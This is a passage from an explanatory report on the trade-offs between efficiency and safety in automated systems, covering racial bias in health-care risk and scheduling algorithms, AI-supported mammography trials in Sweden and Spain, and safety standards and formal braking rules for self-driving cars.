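Only the label changed, so the choice of label must explain the difference between the rows. Few of the driving cases offer such a clean comparison. The table also shows that a health system that selects patients by illness reaches more illness but less of the spending it hopes to reduce.

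The 26.7% in the last row is well below the 46.5% in the simulation. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, whereas a model has to predict them from the previous year's records. A hospital that changed the label would therefore probably see a smaller improvement than the simulation showed.

Doctors who could overrule the scores corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of enrolled patients. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, at the same rate as the doctors did, the share would have been 18.3%. If it had filled the same number of places with the patients the illness model ranked highest, the share would have been 29.2%.

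The developer repeated the analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million commercially insured patients. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the same data and training process. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The figure measures how well the scores matched illness. The paper described a roll-out to hospitals as a goal for a future version.

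Other health systems have chosen different labels. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (2025) describes a model at the University of California, Davis, that predicts the risk of a hospital admission or emergency visit over the next 12 months. The model's developers compared predicted with actual visits across groups defined by race and ethnicity, gender and neighbourhood.

Hospital visits also depend on access to care. In the data Obermeyer and colleagues used, Black patients made nearly twice as many emergency visits as White patients but fewer outpatient visits. A model trained on emergency visits may find people whom ordinary care has failed but miss those who stay away from hospital. Comparing predicted with actual visits would not reveal these missed patients, just as comparing predicted with actual costs did not reveal the cost algorithm's flaw.

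### Worse access and clinical injury

The researchers could see the cost label and the developer reproduced the result, so the link between the label and the unequal selection is documented. The researchers found worse access to a programme.

Obermeyer and colleagues also used other studies to calculate that the differences in blood pressure and blood sugar between Black and White patients with the same score would imply mortality differences of 7.6% and 30%, respectively. These figures describe how much sicker the Black patients already were, not how many deaths were caused by exclusion from the programme.

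How much exclusion hurts a patient depends on how much the programme helps. The researchers ran checks to rule out a large effect of the programme on their health measures in the same year, which would have distorted their comparison. Missing a year of the programme therefore probably made little immediate difference to a patient's blood pressure or blood sugar. Care coordination could still prevent emergencies or produce benefits that take longer to appear, so some injury from exclusion is plausible, but this is an inference.

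### Case managers for patients about to go home

The University of Chicago Medicine wanted its patients to go home as soon as they were ready. In late 2017, its data scientists began work on a model using three years of hospital records, according to an article on the website The Living Library. The model was meant to predict which patients were likely to leave soonest, so that case managers could resolve anything that might delay them, such as a missing prescription or the lack of a ride home.

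In UChicago News' *How algorithms can create inequality in health care*, the physician Marshall Chin explained that the team started with clinical data and found that adding a patient's postcode made the predictions more accurate. People from poor or predominantly Black neighbourhoods tended to stay longer. The postcode probably helped because it reflects things missing from a clinical record, such as how much support a patient is likely to have at home. Using the model would have sent case managers to mostly White, better-educated and more affluent patients, and away from those who most needed help leaving hospital.

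The data scientists noticed the problem themselves and, Chin said, were "horrified" by it. They took it to the hospital's Diversity and Equity Committee. Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues (2018), in *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity*, report that the two groups designed a checklist for building and deploying future models. Such internal checks matter because administrative tools often fall outside medical device regulation.

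Chin described what the model would have done, so no patient appears to have lost a case manager because of it. Because he also co-wrote the paper, the two accounts are not independent. Neither quantifies how uneven the allocation would have been.

Ranking patients by earliest discharge was a poor method even for saving bed-days. Suppose a case manager has time to help only one of two patients. The first will leave in two days, and help would shorten her stay by a quarter of a day. The second will leave in eight days because nobody has arranged care at home, and help would shorten his stay by two days. The ranking puts the first patient ahead, which saves a quarter of a bed-day instead of two. The hospital needed to predict how much a case manager would help each patient, which is harder than predicting a discharge date. Developers of care management algorithms avoid the same difficulty by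 assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.

Removing the postcode would not necessarily have solved the problem. Rajkomar and colleagues advise against relying on leaving a patient's group out of a model's data, because complex models can infer it from other data and leaving out the information may make predictions worse for everyone. For decisions like this one, they suggest equal allocation, giving each group a proportionate share of the resource. If 40% of patients come from poorer neighbourhoods and there are 20 places with a case manager, eight go to those patients. The hospital can do this by setting a different threshold for each group.

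*Equitable hospital length of stay prediction for patients with learning disabilities* (Abakasanga, Kousovista et al., 2025) applies threshold adjustment to another group that a standard model may serve badly. However, giving each group a proportionate share of help doesn't guarantee equal results, because patients in the poorer group may need more help per person and would then still stay in hospital longer.

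### Double-booking the likely no-shows

When a patient misses an appointment, the doctor may have nothing to do until the next patient arrives. Many clinics therefore book two patients into some slots. Scheduling software can improve on guesswork by predicting each patient's chance of turning up and then searching for the schedule that minimizes an objective, usually a weighted sum of the patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and the doctor's overtime.

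*Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2021) analysed how this scheduling affects different groups of patients. The cheapest schedules put the people most likely to miss their appointments into double-booked slots or the slots right after them, where waits are longest. At the large specialty clinic studied, Black patients had a higher no-show rate than other patients. Low income, which makes it harder to get to an appointment, accounts for much of that difference in the United States.

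A clinic morning with five patients and four half-hour slots illustrates the mechanism. Patients A and B always come, while C, D and E each come half the time. Everyone who comes is on time and stays 30 minutes, and the clinic is due to close at 11:00. For simplicity, each minute of waiting, idleness or overtime adds one penalty point. The table compares three ways to book the morning. All times are averages in minutes, and each group's wait includes only patients who come.

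| | Cheapest schedule | B and C swapped | Double-booking moved to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | A | A | A |
| 9:30 | B | C | B |
| 10:00 | D and E | D and E | C |
| 10:30 | C | B | D and E |
| Wait for A and B | 0 | 3.75 | 0 |
| Wait for C, D and E | 7.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total waiting | 11.25 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Doctor's idle time | 18.75 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Doctor's overtime | 3.75 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Cost | 33.75 | 45 | 37.5 |

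In the lowest-cost schedule, D and E are booked into the same slot, and both show up a quarter of the time. When they do, one of them waits half an hour, and so does C if C comes. C has the next slot because C often misses appointments, which gives the doctor a chance to catch up. A and B never wait. The software in this example has no information about race or income, but if C, D and E are the clinic's poorer patients, only poorer patients wait.

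At the real clinic, Samorani and colleagues found that state-of-the-art scheduling made Black patients wait about 30% longer than other patients.

Their remedy is to have the software minimise the waiting time of whichever racial group it expects to wait longest, instead of everyone's waiting time, along with the doctor's idle time and overtime. In the example, one way to do this is to assign every patient who attends the worse-off group's average wait. The schedule that was cheapest under the original objective then costs 48.75, while the other two cost 47.5 each.

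The two alternatives tie because this objective ignores how long the better-off group waits. Swapping B and C narrows the gap between the groups partly by making B wait. Moving the double-booking to the end gives C, D and E the same improvement without making anyone wait longer, but leaves a larger gap. A clinic that adopts such an objective still has to decide whether it wants equal waits or the shortest possible wait for the worse-off group.

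Either alternative adds 3.75 minutes of idle time and 3.75 minutes of overtime for the doctor. On the clinic's own data, Samorani and colleagues report that the new objective eliminated the racial gap at a schedule cost similar to the standard method's. A real clinic has many more patients and possible schedules than the example, so its software is more likely to find a fair schedule that adds little to the schedule cost.

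The new objective requires data on each patient's race, which may raise legal questions. The researchers also tried methods that did not use race, but none achieved both fairness and efficiency. Leaving out predictors that correlate with race, such as postcode and income, tends to make the no-show predictions less accurate and the schedules more expensive.

The 30% gap in waiting time is a documented effect of an efficiency-weighted objective. The researchers have raised the concern that some patients may leave before they see a doctor and return only when they are sicker, but their study measured only waiting time. Long waits could also discourage patients from coming back, which would raise their predicted no-show risk and put them in double-booked slots again.

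Developers continue to promote the practice. *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care* (2025) describes software that uses demographic records to predict which children will miss appointments, so that clinics can use "strategic double booking". For telehealth appointments it reached an AUC of 0.90, meaning that it would rate a randomly chosen missed appointment as riskier than a randomly chosen kept one 90% of the time. Better predictions reduce pointless double-bookings but don't prevent unequal waiting, because if poorer patients do miss more appointments, a more accurate model is also better at sorting them into the worst slots.

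### Discharge tools and readmission

Sending patients home sooner could directly injure those who are not ready to leave. Readmission is the usual balancing measure, since a patient who left too early may soon return. But most research on predicting length of stay has focused on building models from past records, with little attention to how hospitals would use them. Such research can show that a prediction is accurate, but not what happens when staff act on it.

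A tool being gradually deployed across seven hospitals provides more encouraging evidence. Each morning it updates its predictions and shows staff colour-coded alerts with explanations. More than 200 doctors, nurses and case managers use it in their daily reviews. Its developers found that combining its predictions of who could leave within 48 hours with doctors' own predictions made it possible to discharge 10% to 28.7% more patients, with fewer readmissions within 7 and 30 days. More accurate predictions of who is ready to leave can therefore reduce both unnecessary hospital stays and premature discharges.

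After the hospitals adopted the tool, the average stay fell by 0.67 days, though other changes at the hospitals may have contributed. The developers expect the tool to save the health system between $55 million and $72 million a year. The readmission result describes what the combined predictions make possible, so hospitals would need to keep tracking readmissions once staff are under pressure to meet the predicted dates. Readmission figures leave out patients who die at home or whose relatives struggle to care for them.

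Small studies can easily miss harm of this kind. If 15% of patients normally return within 30 days, a study would need about 20,500 patients before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 16%. For the same chance of detecting a rise in deaths from 1% to 1.1%, it would need about 163,000 in each group. A hospital that finds no increase in deaths among a few thousand patients can rule out a large increase but not a modest one.

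### Waiting and under-triage in emergency departments

Emergency departments ration time by urgency. The most dangerous error is under-triage, rating a patient as less urgent than they are. Wang, Sambamoorthi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating fairness of machine learning prediction of prolonged wait times*, used 173,856 visits to test whether a model could predict waits of 30 minutes or more, and whether it was fair across ethnic groups. All the patients were adults whom triage staff had rated level 3 on the five-level Emergency Severity Index.

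That design suits a study of waiting, but it can't detect under-triage. If staff wrongly placed a heart attack patient at level 3, that patient would count as an ordinary level 3 patient, and a correct prediction of a 40-minute wait would count as a success. To find such errors, researchers would have to follow patients with low urgency ratings and count how many soon died or needed intensive care.

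Tools that warn staff about deteriorating patients pose a similar danger. Rajkomar and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that predicts which patients will need intensive care within six hours. If its training data include too few Black patients, it may miss more of them, and staff who rely on its alerts may not notice. The hospital could lower the alert threshold for Black patients, but that would also produce more false alarms for them, and staff might then learn to dismiss even correct alerts about them.

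## Breast screening with fewer radiologist readings

The hospital studies measured who got help and who waited, but not whether anyone's health suffered. Breast screening has better evidence. Researchers in Sweden wanted to reduce how often radiologists read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). They decided in advance how large an increase in cancers appearing after a clear result would count as failure, then randomly assigned about 106,000 women to the old or the new procedure.

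### Two readers for each mammogram

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 people screened than single reading. At that rate, double reading for 100,000 women finds 44 more cancers but requires 100,000 more readings, nearly all of them of healthy women. Many countries are short of radiologists.

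Both readers miss some cancers. An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening. In retrospective studies, 20–30% of them showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. If fewer readings lead radiologists to miss more cancers, the number of interval cancers should rise, which makes it a suitable balancing measure. Counting the cancers found at screening is not enough, because a programme could find more harmless tumours while missing more dangerous ones.

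### How a risk score divides the work

The Swedish trial is called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). It used Transpara, a commercial AI system that gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. In the AI group, the reading worked like this:

1. One radiologist read each image with a score of 1 to 9, and two read each image with a score of 10.
2. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists looked at the image without the marks first.
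3. Radiologists had instructions to recall women in the highest 1% of risk for further tests, except for obvious false alarms.

Radiologists decided whether to recall or clear each woman, and could take doubtful cases to a consensus meeting. In the control group, two radiologists read each image without AI.

Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, the 7% with a score of 10 accounted for 208 of the 244 cancers found.

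### What the trial found

Women at four sites in southwest Sweden joined the trial between April 2021 and December 2022. A computer assigned them to a group after their images were taken. The radiologists knew which group each woman was in, but the women did not.

Because single reading might miss cancers, the researchers checked detection after 80,000 women had enrolled. They could have halted the trial if the AI group's rate had fallen to 3 per 1,000, compared with an expected 5 under standard reading. It was 6.1. The final safety result came in January 2026 from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates for all the women in this table come from a review by Sánchez (2026), *Augmentation or erosion?*

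| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings (first 80,020 women analysed) | 46,345 | 83,231 |
| False positives (same women) | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The number of readings fell by 44%. Lång and colleagues estimate that this would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work at 50 readings an hour, but they did not measure the time saved.

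Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. It would have risen even if every additional cancer found had been harmless, so it is weaker evidence of safety than the interval cancer rate. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers at stage T2 or above, which usually means a tumour larger than 20 mm (38 compared with 48). Gommers and colleagues report that difference without testing it statistically.

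### The non-inferiority margin

Because no trial can prove that two procedures are exactly equally safe, researchers choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening they will accept. The new procedure passes only if the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. In MASAI, the margin was 20% more interval cancers than in the control group.

The control group had 176 interval cancers per 100,000 women, so the AI group could have up to 211 and stay within the margin. It had 155. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, which corresponds to about 114 to 208 interval cancers per 100,000 women in the AI group. The AI procedure passed narrowly, since the top of that range is just below 211. The result rules out a large increase in interval cancers but doesn't establish that AI reduces them.

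The investigators chose the margin themselves. The trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), lists the regional authority Region Skåne as the responsible party and Kristina Lång as principal investigator. Its only justification for the 20% margin is a balance between interval cancers and workload. The registration appeared three days before the first women enrolled, so the researchers could not have chosen the margin to suit the results.

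A margin of this kind implies a rate of exchange between safety and efficiency, as the weights in a driving reward do. At the limit of the margin, the programme would accept 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women in return for about 92,000 fewer readings, or one more interval cancer for every 52 hours of radiologists' time saved. Nobody published that calculation, and some women might think 52 hours too little to justify another interval cancer. Testing a stricter margin of 10% would have required nearly four times as many women, assuming the two procedures were equally safe. Under that margin, the data the researchers collected would have been inconclusive.

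### What took the second reader's place

MASAI doesn't show that removing a reader is harmless. According to the older meta-analysis, programmes that dropped the second reader without a replacement would detect about 44 fewer cancers per 100,000 women. In MASAI, the Swedish radiologists saw the scores and the marks, and the second reader concentrated on the images most likely to contain cancer. The trial tested these measures together, so a clinic that used the score to save readings but switched off the marks would be using a procedure nobody had tested.

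The result also depends on researchers being able to count the harm, which they could do by looking up later diagnoses in a cancer registry. It is much harder to identify patients who left a nursing home too early because their insurer stopped paying. Other organisations with throughput goals could copy the method by setting a limit on harm before comparing the faster procedure with current practice, but they cannot assume they would get the same result.

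### Leaving low-risk images unread

A bolder proposal is to let software report low-risk images as normal without a radiologist looking at them. The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested this on 31,301 women. CenterWatch's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)* states the trial's hypothesis that strategies based on the software's score could cut the workload by more than half.

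In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues report a trial in which each woman's images went through two procedures in parallel. In one, two radiologists read every image without AI. In the other, the AI system Transpara classified images with scores of 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The AI procedure cut readings by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 without AI. It also recalled 14.8% more women, so it failed the trial's non-inferiority test for recalls.

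The totals don't show that the AI procedure missed some cancers that standard reading found. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports 24 such cancers, along with 54 that the AI procedure found and standard reading missed. Eleven of the 24 were among the 19,917 images that no radiologist would have read. Nine of those 11 were in tomosynthesis scans, which build a layered image of the breast.

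Together, the two trials show the effect of changing the cut-off. The table lists the number of cancers that radiologists found in low-scoring images. A policy of leaving those images unread would have missed all of these cancers at that screening.

| Images left unread | Share of all images | Cancers missed per 100,000 women | Images per missed cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, scores 1–7 | 76% | 15 | 5,100 |
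| MASAI, scores 1–9 | 92% | 90 | 1,000 |
| AITIC, scores 1–7 | 64% | 35 | 1,800 |
| AITIC, scores 1–7, standard mammograms only | 62% | 12 | 5,400 |
| AITIC, scores 1–7, tomosynthesis only | 66% | 64 | 1,000 |

Moving the MASAI cut-off from 7 to 9 would remove another 16% of the images and miss six times as many cancers. At 50 readings an hour, radiologists spent about 100 hours per cancer found on images scored 1 to 7, and about four hours per cancer found on images scored 8 or 9. The choice of cut-off depends on how a programme weighs a missed cancer against radiologists' time, and setting a braking threshold in automated driving involves the same kind of trade-off.

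All these figures are based on few cancers. The rate of 15 per 100,000 comes from six women, and the true value could plausibly be between 6 and 33. The figures also leave out cancers that the radiologists overlooked.

The Spanish procedure found 30 more cancers overall, despite the 11 in unread images. The additional ones came from the images that radiologists read with AI support, so a clinic could keep that benefit and still have one person read the rest. In Córdoba this would have taken 19,917 more readings, or about 36 hours of reading per cancer if the reader had spotted all 11. OncoDaily describes most of the 11 as subtle, so the reader might well have missed some.

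A missed cancer may also do little harm if the next screening catches it in time. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes a study by Chen and colleagues in which the cancers missed by AI were often smaller and had not spread microscopically to the lymph nodes. The researchers concluded that radiologists could probably trust low-risk results in an annual programme. Most women in the Swedish and Spanish programmes wait a year and a half or two years between screenings, which gives a missed tumour longer to grow. AITIC could not measure the consequences of missed cancers because its design did not allow an assessment of interval cancers. MASAI did assess them, but a radiologist read every image, so its result does not show whether leaving images unread is safe.

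Researchers have proposed the same shortcut for chest X-rays. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* argues that reading long runs of normal images may make radiologists more likely to miss something, which would be a safety reason for removing those images from their workload. But 1% to 20% of chest X-rays show an abnormality, whereas well under 1% of screening mammograms show cancer. Software that wrongly cleared 2% of abnormal chest X-rays would miss 20 to 400 abnormal images per 100,000 X-rays.

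### One clinic and one product

All the MASAI readings took place at one unit, with one make of mammography machine and one version of one AI system. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. Less experienced readers working alone might do worse.

AITIC adds evidence from a second country, but it used the same version of Transpara. An expert position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, cites non-randomised studies in which detection rose by 17% and 18%, but other differences between the women or clinics compared could account for those increases. More randomised evidence is expected from a trial of 700,000 women at 30 British sites, which Yesil (2026) describes in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*. The trial tests software as the second reader, so a person would still see every image.

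ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that several breast screening programmes in Sweden and Denmark already use AI, largely because they are short of staff.

### Overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have troubled the patient, who is then treated unnecessarily. The concern is greatest for in situ cancers, which have not invaded the surrounding tissue and may never do so. At MASAI's interim analysis, the AI group had 41 more detected cancers than the control group, 22 of them in situ.

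According to the European position paper, most of the additional cancers in the full trial were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. This evidence is not conclusive, because some small invasive cancers also grow slowly. Per 100,000 women, AI-supported reading found about 140 more cancers at screening, while interval cancers fell by only about 21, or 62 at the favourable end of the confidence interval. Without AI, most of the additional cancers would therefore have been found at a later screening or not at all. Lång's team plans to study the next screening round, which should find fewer cancers if AI mainly detects them earlier. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

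### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to go along with a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong. Sánchez reviewed a mammography experiment that measured this bias and an eye-tracking study of people reading images, and reports that accuracy fell sharply when the AI gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In another trial, doctors trained to use AI still followed its errors. Sánchez classes the evidence of harm as preliminary because it comes from single studies or weak designs.

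The practical effect of this bias depends on how often the software is wrong. Suppose 25 visible cancers per 100,000 women receive a low score, and a radiologist would find 20 of them unaided but only 12 after seeing the score. The bias would then cause eight more missed cancers per 100,000 women, even though the radiologist's detection rate for those 25 cancers would fall from 80% to 48%.

MASAI's designers used the bias deliberately, expecting low scores to make radiologists less inclined to recall healthy women and high scores to make them look more closely. They saw no sign of harmful bias because false positives did not rise. The false-positive rate measures needless recalls, but not cancers dismissed because of a low score. The interval cancer rate is the better check for those.

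In a rough comparison of the trials, among standard mammograms with scores of 1 to 7, Swedish radiologists who saw the score found 15 cancers per 100,000 women, and Spanish radiologists who didn't see it found 12. Seeing the score does not seem to have made the Swedish readers miss more cancers, although eight cancers in all are too few to be sure. Lång told AuntMinnie in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that her team would also run the software on the control group's images, which would let them compare how radiologists read images of similar risk with and without the score.

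Independent judgement is worth protecting because human readers and AI miss different cancers. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the AI missed eight of 95 cancers, of which seven were visible as masses and none were in dense breasts. Of the 15 cancers that at least one first reader missed, only seven were masses and three were in dense breasts.

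Radiologists' judgement could weaken after years of using AI. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may come to rely on AI too much once studies have shown it to be safe. Sánchez cites a before-and-after study of colonoscopy in which doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths when working without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had used it routinely. Other changes over the same period may have contributed to the fall.

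## How the safety of automated driving is assured

The Swedish screening trial set a limit on harm in advance and then counted the harm. Developers of automated cars can seldom do this before launch, because fatal crashes are too rare. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) puts the rate for human drivers at about one death per million hours of driving. A car with the same rate would have a 37% chance of driving a million hours without killing anyone. To be 95% confident that a car was safer, a developer would need about three million hours without a death, or 90 million miles at 30 mph. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, argue that any change to the planning software would mean starting the test again.

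Developers and regulators therefore also use engineering standards, written safety arguments, fixed driving rules and legal powers. These differ in what a developer must show about the trade-off between progress and risk, and in whether anyone checks it before a crash.

### Faults, and harm without a fault

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. It covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or software that departs from its design. For each hazard, developers assess how badly it could injure someone, how often the car would be in a situation where that could happen, and how easily a person could prevent the injury. The resulting risk level determines how much they must do to reduce it.

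A poorly weighted objective can pass this process, because the developer only has to show that the car carries out the design reliably. If an engineer sets the collision penalty far too low, ISO 26262 helps ensure that the computer applies that penalty correctly. Tesla's rolling stop and the one-second hold on braking in Uber's test cars both worked as designed. Koopman and Widen (2024) observe in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that the standard implicitly treats a system as safe if it perfectly implements its design.

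ISO 21448 fits most of the driving cases better. It covers harm that occurs without a fault, because the specification has a gap or the system performs inadequately in some situation. Cruise's software misjudged where a pedestrian had hit the car, which was a performance shortfall. The missing check for a person under the car was a gap in the specification, as was Waymo's rule that clearing the way for other vehicles could override a stop for a school bus.

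A developer justifying a braking threshold under ISO 21448 would have to look for situations in which late braking could injure someone, including ones nobody had thought of, and show that the remaining risk was not unreasonable. The standard uses the ISO 26262 definition of unreasonable risk, which is risk judged "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". That definition gives no numerical limit, so two developers could follow the standard and choose very different thresholds.

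ISO 21448 also assumes that developers can find enough of the dangerous situations before release. Koopman and Widen doubt this, because there may be many hazards that are each very rare. Suppose there are 10,000 hazards, and a car meets each one once every 100 million miles. The car would meet some hazard every 10,000 miles, but a million miles of testing would reveal only about 100 of them.

ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification published in 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. A developer can use it to connect a risk criterion for the whole vehicle to the design choices and tests meant to meet it, but still has to justify the criterion.

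### A safety case for delayed braking

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, requires developers to produce a safety case and consider the vehicle's overall risk. It strongly recommends adding up the risks from separate hazards. Developers must also track safety performance indicators, which measure whether the safety case still holds once the cars are on the road. But the standard leaves developers to define what counts as acceptably safe, and *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) points out that it does not prescribe a design process.

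Suppose a company wants its car to hold off emergency braking for 0.3 seconds while a second sensor checks whether the hazard is real. One fragment of its safety case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | At up to 40 km/h on city streets, the hold does not increase the total expected harm to people inside and outside the car. |
| Argument | The hold prevents more harm from needless hard braking than it adds by delaying necessary braking. It applies only if the car could still stop in time afterwards. Otherwise the car brakes at once. |
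| Evidence | Replays of recorded alarms with and without the hold, track tests with a pedestrian dummy on wet and dry roads, and data on rear-end collisions after hard braking |
| In-service measure | The distance between the car and the hazard whenever the hold has delayed braking for a real emergency. If it ever falls below 1 metre, the company switches off the hold in every car and revises the case. |

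At 40 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared (m/s²) needs 8.8 metres to stop, and it travels another 3.3 metres during the hold. The hold could therefore apply only to hazards farther away than about 12 metres plus a margin for error.

The argument also needs numbers. Suppose that 990 of every 1,000 alarms are false and that each needless hard stop has a 1 in 500 chance of injuring someone in a rear-end collision. Without the hold, the false alarms cause about two injuries. If the hold filters out 90% of the false alarms, the rest cause about 0.2. The hold then reduces total injuries only if it raises the chance of injury in each of the ten real emergencies by less than 18 percentage points. If the company counts an injured pedestrian as ten times as bad as a typical rear-end injury, the limit falls to 1.8 points.

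Writing this down lets a reviewer see and dispute the weight the company gives to each person's injury. It also shows why the in-service measure should not be a count of injuries. At the stricter limit, the hold would add one pedestrian injury in about every 5,600 alarms, so a company that waited for injuries would learn of a problem very late.

Uber's hold would have failed a review of its safety argument, because it applied only when the permitted braking was already too weak to prevent a collision. A reviewer could have found this flaw in the design documents, without crash data.

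Companies write their own safety cases, which is a weakness. A company could submit a long case that never mentions the hold, or choose a claim that is easy to prove. Koopman and Widen warn that companies mainly concerned with compliance have a strong incentive to interpret a standard's definitions in the cheapest way. They propose redefining acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints, of which a limit on total risk would be only one. A developer could not then offset a breach of traffic law, or extra danger to pedestrians, with a gain elsewhere.

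### Limits outside the objective

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the model that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed, places such limits outside the objective. The planner can weigh speed and comfort however its developer likes, but a separate set of rules restricts what it may do. The rules formalise five pieces of common sense:

- Don't hit someone from behind.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
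- Don't take right of way that others have not given.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

The rule against hitting someone from behind sets a minimum gap between two cars in the same lane. It assumes that the front car suddenly brakes hard, and that the rear car speeds up during its reaction time before it starts braking. The minimum gap is

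d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_r) − v_f² / (2 × b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's reaction time and a is its greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_r or harder, while the front car brakes at b_f at most.

If both cars travel at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), the reaction time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b_r is 4 m/s² and b_f is 8 m/s², the gap is 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1, or about 25.7 metres.

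If the gap becomes too small, the rear car has to start braking within its reaction time and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that follows this rule never hits the car ahead, as long as the assumptions hold. The car starts at a safe distance. When the gap first shrinks to the minimum, the car still has just enough room to stop in the worst case, so it either stops or recovers a safe distance, and the same reasoning applies the next time the gap shrinks to the minimum. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the rule for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars travelling towards each other.

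The guarantee depends on the assumed reaction time and braking rates, so choosing these values again involves a trade-off between safety and speed. In the table, both cars travel at 54 km/h. The last column shows how many 5-metre cars could pass in an hour if they all kept exactly the minimum gap.

| Reaction time | Rear car's braking (m/s²) | Front car's braking (m/s²) | Minimum gap | Cars per lane per hour |
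|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4 | 8 | 25.7 m | 1,760 |
| 1 s | 4 | 8 | 38.1 m | 1,250 |
| 0.5 s | 4 | Unlimited | 39.8 m | 1,210 |
| 0.5 s | 6 | 8 | 15.0 m | 2,700 |
| 0.5 s | 6 | 6 | 10.3 m | 3,520 |

The assumptions in the last row allow twice as much traffic as those in the first. But if the front car then brakes at 8 m/s² instead of the assumed 6, the rear car can hit it at about 27 km/h even while following the rule.

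Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, writing that traffic could not flow normally if a car assumed that the one in front could stop instantly. They wanted rules that allow "agile" driving, and they argue that regulators should set the values. *Vision Zero* (2019) extends the formula to other patterns of braking and aims to prevent collisions without reducing traffic throughput.

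*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, defines the rear car's braking rate as the hardest braking that is still comfortable. A developer who wants a gentler ride must therefore leave a longer gap. Uber, by contrast, limited how hard and how abruptly its test cars could brake without requiring them to keep a greater distance.

The braking rate a developer assumes also affects pedestrians. Suppose a parked van hides a person who might step out 20 metres ahead. Setting the front car's speed to zero in the formula gives the highest speed at which the car could still stop for them. That speed is 36 km/h if the developer assumes braking at 4 m/s² and 46 km/h at 7 m/s². If the road is wet and the car brakes at only 5 m/s², a car travelling at 46 km/h would hit the person at about 26 km/h.

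IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard, applies to RSS and similar models. It specifies which assumptions about other road users a model has to include, such as how hard the car ahead might brake, but does not prescribe particular reaction times or braking rates. A developer who follows it has to state these assumptions explicitly, so a reviewer can challenge them.

Limits outside the objective also depend on what the car perceives. A rule about safe distances can't protect someone whose position or movement the software misjudges, as in the Uber and Cruise crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore also call for at least two independent sensing systems that can each detect any object.

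### Tests before approval in Britain and under UN rules

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a self-driving car before it can drive on the road without a human monitoring it. Authorised cars are meant to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

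The government published ten draft safety principles for consultation in June 2026, in *Automated vehicles* (2026). BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, reported that the consultation would run until 9 September and that the final version was due to go before Parliament in 2027. The principles describe behaviour that examiners can test. Several bear directly on a trade-off between progress and risk:

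- Cars should obey traffic law, including speed limits. This would rule out a rolling stop even if a developer could show that it saved time at almost no risk.
- Cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". A planner that counted only the danger to its own passengers would be hard to defend.
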